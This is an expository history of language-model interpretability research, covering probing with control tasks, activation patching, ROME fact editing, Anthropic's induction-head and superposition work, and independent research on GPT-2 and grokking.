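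Transformers also gave researchers attention heads to examine. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether each of its 144 heads tracked grammatical relations by checking which other word each word attended to most. One head matched direct objects with their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beat such a rule, at 70.4% to 70.2%, and no head did well on grammar as a whole. In the middle layers, more than half of all attention went to a marker that separates passages. Small changes in that attention hardly affected BERT's output, so Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the marker when their function does not apply.

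### What a successful probe shows

The most common method was probing. A researcher freezes a language model, collects its activations for many words, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property such as each word's part of speech. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain the information in some form. But the probe may have learned the task by itself, and the model may never use that information. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Zhang and Bowman showed that probes did quite well on LSTMs with random weights.

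Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much the probe contributes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task used. "Cat" might always get tag 17 and "run" tag 3, whatever the sentence. These tags follow no rule of language, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

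selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. The results for part of speech, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

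The three probes looked equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorize nearly any tags. A probe of this kind, trained to link each word to the word it grammatically depends on, scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones. Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate on part of speech than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, so their higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

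Others questioned the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which required less tuning of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) described a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, although other tests suggested it was learning little by itself. The paper disputed the assumption that success on the control task's random tags must come from the probe. Activations contain the identity of each word, which is most of what the task requires.

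Control tasks also do not show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes recovered it from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The same design trained on mixed tenses gave 82.9%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, replacing them with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed a property from a model's activations and checked whether its predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property.

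### From reading activations to replacing them

The best paper at the 2018 workshop, by Giulianelli and colleagues, had already combined probing with intervention. When a probe misidentified a subject as singular or plural, the researchers adjusted the hidden state toward the correct answer, and the network's predictions improved. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), used a method from the statistics of cause and effect to turn such interventions into a general measurement.

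Their subject was gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find how much of this passes through one component, the researcher runs the "nurse" sentence but replaces that component's activation with its value from the "man" sentence:

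indirect effect = (ratio for "nurse" with the replaced activation) / (ratio for "nurse") − 1

If the replacement raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the indirect effect would be 1. This kind of replacement is now called activation patching. Vig and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with 144 attention heads on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and found that changing only 10 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. They did not find the effect concentrated in so few heads in a network with random weights.

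Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used a similar swap in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) then used swaps to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds three numbers by first computing x + y at some location and then adding z. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. When such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

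Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks trained on a difficult logic task. A BERT model scored 88.5% and partly matched the proposed algorithm, while an LSTM scored 46.3% and did not match it. The method is much stricter than probing, but the researcher has to think of the right algorithm first.

### Facts in the MLP layers

Attention had received most of the study, although MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its incoming weights are a key kᵢ, which matches certain patterns in the text, and its outgoing weights are a value vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Leaving out the bias terms:

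MLP output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) sampled 160 of the 65,536 feed-forward neurons in a 16-layer model and had NLP graduate students read the 25 passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, while in upper layers they shared a topic, such as television shows. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three passages were enough for a pattern, one student judged each neuron, and nobody looked at weaker activations. Support from the neurons' values, the vectors they add to the layer's output, was more modest. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most was the one that followed the neuron's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

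Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined this picture with activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL correctly predicts "Seattle". They ran the model three times: normally, then with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", then with the noise but with one activation restored from the normal run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the contribution of MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at 1.6.

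Their editing method, ROME, then tried to rewrite a fact in one middle MLP layer. It computes a key k* from the neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name, and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the table of outgoing weights, W, to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, reflects how the layer's keys usually vary, and the formula uses it to disturb other stored associations as little as possible.

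In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited model preferred the new answer essentially every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. It kept the right answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%. The edits worked in only one direction. A model given a new fact about the Space Needle did not gain the matching fact about the city. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stored facts, but later researchers challenged this conclusion.

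### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2022 two groups were studying transformers with overlapping tools, and only one called its work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term:

- In the narrow technical sense, it means finding causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any description of a model's internals.
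- In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by the community that grew up around the Circuits thread and AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The study of BERT's attention is mechanistic only in the broad technical and broad cultural senses. Vig's work also meets the narrow technical definition, but not the narrow cultural one, because it came from outside the newer mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the boundary just as inconsistent in a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though ROME depends on it.

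### The dispute over credit

They mainly complained that the newcomers had continued an existing field without reading its literature. Popular introductions began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticized one paper for ignoring about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra was not a neutral judge, having published in the older tradition since 2018.

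According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers answered partly that they had different aims. Many came from outside NLP because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. From 2023 they published more at machine learning conferences, though Nanda conceded that they had not done the same at specialist NLP venues. ACL's former restrictions on preprints had been one deterrent.

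The charge is strongest for activation patching. Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper, but Vig's and Geiger's groups had both used it on language models in 2020, and the ROME paper itself cited Vig.

In their study of an LSTM, Lakretz and colleagues wrote of a "neural circuit" and sought a "mechanistic understanding" a year before the Circuits thread opened. They also tested the units they studied by removing them. The later work on curve detectors traced a computation back to the pixels and rebuilt it by hand, which the LSTM study did not attempt.

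The charge that mechanistic interpretability repeated earlier language processing research is weak in the case of attention heads. Clark and colleagues had described what individual heads attend to. In 2022, Anthropic researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated sequence, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this went beyond earlier work.

### Shared methods since 2024

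By 2024, many NLP researchers had adopted the newer label, "mechanistic interpretability", partly because it attracted students and funding. *Causal Abstraction*, a general treatment of Geiger's theory first posted in 2023, now has the subtitle "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability". NLP researchers still worked more on linguistics than the original mechanistic interpretability researchers, who focused more on circuits, and the two groups preferred different conferences.

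The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that the communities are merging mainly concerns methods, which can spread even if the communities stay separate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the key-value memories in Geva's account of MLP layers with sparse autoencoders, the newer community's best-known tool, and finds them nearly as interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, teaches Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a standard check on probes.

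Recent experiments use the same check alongside interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a given activation will succeed. Success depends partly on how early the activation occurs in the model's reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the activation's position. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot show whether a model needs the information. It also begins by ruling out memorization. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, its probes scored at least 99.97%, while the control probes stayed at about 50%.

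## Anthropic takes the method to transformers, 2021 to 2022

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Olah led its work on interpretability. That year Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda tried to explain how language models work. In December the company began publishing the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website of interactive articles that continued Distill's practice of publishing comments and replications from other researchers. A forum notice titled *transformer circuits* linked to the first article and to YouTube videos explaining it in more detail.

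The method that had worked on InceptionV1 did not carry over directly to transformers. In an image classifier, fixed weights connect one neuron to another, whereas an attention head computes which tokens to connect for each text. Most MLP neurons also had no obvious meaning. The group therefore began with transformers that had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers with both.

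### The residual stream as a sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the transformer's equations in a form that would be very slow to run but is easier to read. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector for a token at any depth is a plain sum:

x = the token's embedding + the outputs of all earlier layers

The embedding is the vector that the model first assigns to the token. Suppose layer 1 writes to this sum through a table of weights W_out and layer 5 reads from it through a table W_in. The product W_in · W_out then describes a direct connection between the two layers, even though three others lie between them.

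A single head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily operate without affecting each other. But the stream as a whole is crowded. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one.

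The framework also clarified part of the old dispute about whether neurons are special. Rotating the residual stream does not change the model's behavior if the weight tables around it are adjusted to compensate, so there is no reason to expect an individual dimension of the stream to be meaningful. In an MLP layer, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's researchers say that such a layer has a "privileged basis".

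### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head has four tables of weights: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. In the usual description, the head computes a query W_Q·xᵢ for the current token i, and a key W_K·xⱼ and a value W_V·xⱼ for each token j up to and including i. The dot product of query and key is the score for that pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into the proportions Aᵢⱼ. The head mixes the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by W_O.

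Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four tables only ever act as two products:

score for tokens i and j = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

output at token i = the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The first product is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The second is the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what information the head moves from those tokens. Researchers can study the two separately. If they freeze the attention proportions at their values from one run, the rest of an attention-only model is linear.

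These products still refer to the dimensions of the residual stream, which mean nothing by themselves. In a one-layer model, multiplying by the embedding table W_E and the unembedding table W_U, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token, expresses both circuits in terms of tokens:

QK circuit = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the score that one token gives to another. An entry in the OV table is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next word. For attention heads, this solved the problem that Olah had compared to a program with no variable names. But the tables are large, with 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

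### What small models can do

A transformer with no layers is just W_U W_E. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

One attention layer adds rules that relate an earlier token, the current token and the next token. After "keep … in", for example, a head can raise the probability of "mind". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mainly to copy, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next.

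The equations also predicted a specific kind of mistake. Because the QK table links the earlier token to the current one and the OV table links the earlier token to the next one, a head cannot link all three tokens at once. If it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. They did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance.

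The researchers were cautious about claiming to have "fully understood" the one-layer model. Its algorithm was no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold billions of table entries in mind, and the researchers had no good way to summarize them.

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written, through its queries, keys or values. In the two-layer model that Olah and colleagues examined most closely, the important connections ran through the keys and produced what the group named induction heads.

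### An induction head, step by step

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Take the tokens "lamp river seven lamp", for which the expected continuation is "river". Two heads have to cooperate:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it.
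2. In layer 2, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "lamp", and compares it with keys that it builds from the copied information.
3. The best match is "river", the token that came after "lamp". The OV circuit copies "river" and raises its score as the next token.

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Match with the query "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | nothing | no |
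| 2 | river | "lamp" came before | yes |
| 3 | seven | "river" came before | no |
| 4 | lamp | "seven" came before | no |

If, for example, the match scored 6 and the other three positions scored 0, softmax would put over 99% of the head's attention on "river". If the text then continues with "river", the same steps predict "seven". When there is no earlier match, the head attends to a special marker at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

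The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights to see whether the QK circuit matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies them, as the account requires. Every induction head in the model scored near the top on measures of both.

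The previous-token head seems trivial until one knows that a later head depends on it. Describing what each head attends to, as the earlier study of BERT had done, would have missed this dependence. Elhage and colleagues said that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that their contribution was using them to reverse engineer models.

They later found a software bug that had distorted their diagram of how the heads in this model connect. The corrected diagram kept the link from the previous-token head but added others. Two of the induction heads also took input from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small circuit was more complex than they had first described.

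### From repeated words to in-context learning

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size.

They measured in-context learning broadly, by how much easier the later tokens in a text are to predict than the earlier ones. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, in units called nats. The size of the in-context learning score is

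average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

A score of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. These included small models with one to six layers, with or without MLPs, Anthropic's full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few models with a modified design. They saved copies of each model throughout training and found that the in-context learning score rose suddenly early on, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. The rise happened roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and somewhat sooner in the small models. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a bump there. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the sudden rise nor the bump.

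The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as induction would suggest. The models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. In one experiment they changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before it:

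new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from trained models and measured the score again. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The results for small models with MLPs were harder to interpret, because an MLP layer may depend on a head's output in complicated ways. They did not run this experiment on the full-scale models.

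For those, they gave three further arguments. The first was a set of examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed their test for induction also followed a sentence through English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next in translation. Another attended to earlier examples of the same category in an invented labelling task. It put about 65% of its attention on the right examples, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the four categories. The second argument was that the mechanism could naturally extend from matching identical tokens to matching similar ones. The third was continuity, since large models showed the same sudden change as small ones.

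Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for large models seems generous. Each full-scale model had only about 15 saved copies, so the timing of its changes is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues also described a plausible alternative, that the sudden change happens when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that form at that point, and larger models have room for more of the others.

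The measure is also a problem. After the change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score, although the larger model is far better at learning tasks from examples. The larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score ignores. A mechanism could therefore explain the whole score and still leave out much of what people usually mean by in-context learning. Later researchers examined this gap directly.

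### Why MLP neurons blocked progress

All of this work avoided the MLP layers. The researchers could analyze attention-only models because, with the attention patterns held fixed, they could multiply the weight matrices together without interpreting the activations in between. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents this, so researchers have to work out what the activations represent, as they had with InceptionV1. This was harder in language models, where polysemantic neurons were especially common. Despite considerable effort, the group had understood almost nothing in the first MLP layer of any model.

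Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to design the problem away. They replaced the usual nonlinear function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax produces a proportion for each neuron in the layer, and the function multiplies each neuron's activation by that proportion, so large activations suppress small ones. For example, the function turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. It therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron.

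Used alone, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller. With LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, added after SoLU, models of up to about 50 billion parameters closely matched the performance of ordinary ones.

To measure the benefit, three of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which type of model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. For models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They examined 60 neurons per model, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

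SoLU let the group see what MLP neurons could represent. Neurons in early layers often joined tokens into words or recognized a word in one language. For example, three separate neurons recognized "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons in middle layers represented more abstract ideas, and one responded to numbers that count people. Neurons in late layers turned words back into tokens, for example by predicting "rag" after "st" in "stragglers".

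But LayerNorm probably still let the model spread features thinly over many neurons, which SoLU was meant to prevent. LayerNorm scales a vector of small activations back up, so a feature spread this way can regain its influence. In an informal, unblinded check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". The weaker activations included many more unrelated words after LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to interpret and may have hidden others. They later lost confidence in judging neurons by their strongest activations.

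Models did worse when SoLU discouraged features from sharing neurons, and recovered once LayerNorm let features share again. The Anthropic group called this circumstantial evidence for superposition. But they had originally added LayerNorm to keep activations at a suitable scale and make training easier, which could also explain part of the recovery.

### A network small enough to show superposition

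Superposition had been a hypothesis since the car neuron in InceptionV1, but nobody could check it there because nobody had a list of the features the network was supposed to contain. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) got around this by inventing the features.

Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

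h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature in the smaller space. Training reduces the loss

L = the sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much an error on it costs.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, and storing more is never worthwhile. The smallest case shows what ReLU changes. Let n = 2 and m = 1, and give the features opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network behaves as follows:

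- Input (0.8, 0): h = 0.8, and the output is (0.8, 0), which is exactly right.
- Input (0, 0.5): h = −0.5, and the output is (0, 0.5), also right.
- Input (0.8, 0.5): h = 0.3, and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong on both features.

One number can thus hold two features as long as they rarely occur together. If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S and both are equally important, this arrangement has an average loss of p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other has an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. When both features are always present (p = 1), sharing is worse, with a loss of 0.33 compared with 0.08. When each is present a tenth of the time, sharing is about nine times better, with a loss of 0.003 compared with 0.031. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57.

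This point depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing a dimension is better than dropping the second feature only when p is below 0.16, because errors from sharing also affect the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension, which matched the team's calculations.

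### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

When a network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, the arrangement depended on how sparse the features were. When features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

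When five features form a regular pentagon, switching one on at full strength produces readings of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias reduces the two false readings of 0.31. The bias also lowers the true reading, so the network lengthens its directions slightly to compensate.

Larger networks showed the same kind of order. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had. If Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the fraction is

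Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (the sum over all j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²)

A feature in a pair of opposites gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The fractions clustered at a few values instead of varying smoothly with sparsity: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a twisted, cube-like shape called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. The toy model likewise works best when its features interfere with one another as little as possible.

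The pentagon stretched to give one feature more room when that feature became more common than the rest. If the feature instead became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and the pentagon collapsed into two pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat geometry was partly specific to their setup.

### From the toy model to real networks

The experiment showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. Because the researchers had generated the features themselves, they could read each feature's direction from W and see that there were more directions than dimensions. They also showed that a small network can compute at least the absolute value function on features stored in superposition.

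Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that a trained model may be a noisy, compressed version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. They said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Their main experiments assumed that features were independent and absent from most inputs, which may not be true of language models. They also found "feature" hard to define. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but nobody could check this for a given model. Researchers were still arguing in 2026 over whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons.

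Anthropic continued to use toy models to study the consequences of superposition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examined how superposition can also affect the weights between features. They had come to see this as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, not just on one prompt.

If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, as the hypothesis proposes, no rotation of its activations can give every feature its own axis. With SoLU, Anthropic had tried to train models that contained less superposition. The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and search its activations for many more directions than it had neurons, which researchers soon began to do with sparse autoencoders.

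## Independent researchers and open tools, 2022 to 2024

Anthropic's researchers worked mostly on private models, but their equations applied to any transformer whose weights were available. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 124 million parameters, so it can run on an ordinary laptop. From 2022, independent researchers, students and a small nonprofit used it and tiny networks they trained themselves to produce two of the field's best-known results. One explained how a one-layer transformer adds numbers, and the other traced how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to finish a sentence.

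### Tools for public models

An early tool for GPT-2 came from a blogger. In 2020 a writer using the name nostalgebraist posted the "logit lens" on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people concerned about AI risk. Logits are the scores for possible next tokens, which a transformer normally computes only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same final step to the residual stream x after any earlier layer. Leaving out a rescaling step:

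guess after layer n = softmax(W_U · xₙ)

In GPT-2 the guesses usually approach the final prediction gradually. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers favoured "oreceptor" and later ones the correct "oregressive". The method needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on two other families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and added a small trained correction for each layer.

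In 2022 Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic to work independently, released TransformerLens, a free library for loading GPT-2 and similar models. Researchers can use it to read or replace any activation in a few lines of code. Nanda also wrote tutorials and a list of open problems for newcomers.

Small models suited people with little computing power because circuit research requires many short experiments and no expensive training run. A researcher can run a model on a sentence, run it again with one head's activation changed, and repeat this for every head. On GPT-2 small, each run takes a fraction of a second. But nobody knew how much of what they found would hold for models a thousand times larger.

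### Forums and training programs

This community's main publishing forums were LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum, where a post could appear as soon as it was written and readers could suggest improvements. For example, two readers of the logit lens post suggested an additional comparison with the model's input, and the author added it. Members also met at invitation-only workshops and in Discord and Slack groups, and one Discord group ran a reading group.

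The forums also isolated their users. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers did not know that the community existed, and its members may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. No referee required people posting there to cite earlier work or run particular controls. Their posts were also awkward to credit. Teaching notes from the Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, attribute the logit lens to "an anonymous blog post".

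Training programs brought in people with no background in the subject. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB with 28 participants in January 2022 and planned about 40 places for a second round that August. For the following winter, Redwood announced REMIX, a paid research program in mechanistic interpretability. Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each and did not require experience in interpretability. Participants would spend the first week repeating Redwood's experiments, then work in small groups to explain new behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small.

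MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety research, became another important route into the field. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda's MATS scholars studied remotely for a month, ending with a research sprint whose results helped decide who would continue. ARENA, based in London, taught practical skills and put its exercises online. Charities funded much of this activity. Some of the newcomers went on to do early work on sparse autoencoders. By July 2025, the field had grown to hundreds of researchers, from a handful five years earlier.

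### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough to examine completely. Three of the five authors were independent researchers. The network was a transformer with one layer, 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to add them and wrap around at 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so the researchers could check the network's answer for every one.

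They trained the network on 30% of the questions. It quickly learned to answer those but continued to fail on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". It was puzzling because the network seemed to learn the general rule suddenly, after thousands of passes with no apparent progress.

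Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. Angles suit the task because they wrap around by themselves: 450° is the same direction as 90°. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 360° × k/113. The network then works in four steps:

1. The embedding represents a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle:

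   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights use these to score every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest total.

An ordinary clock with 12 hours shows how this works. With k = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 4 and 11, start with the angles 120° and 330°. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0.87, and their sines are 0.87 and −0.5. The identities then give

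cos(sum) = (−0.5)(0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(sum) = (0.87)(0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1

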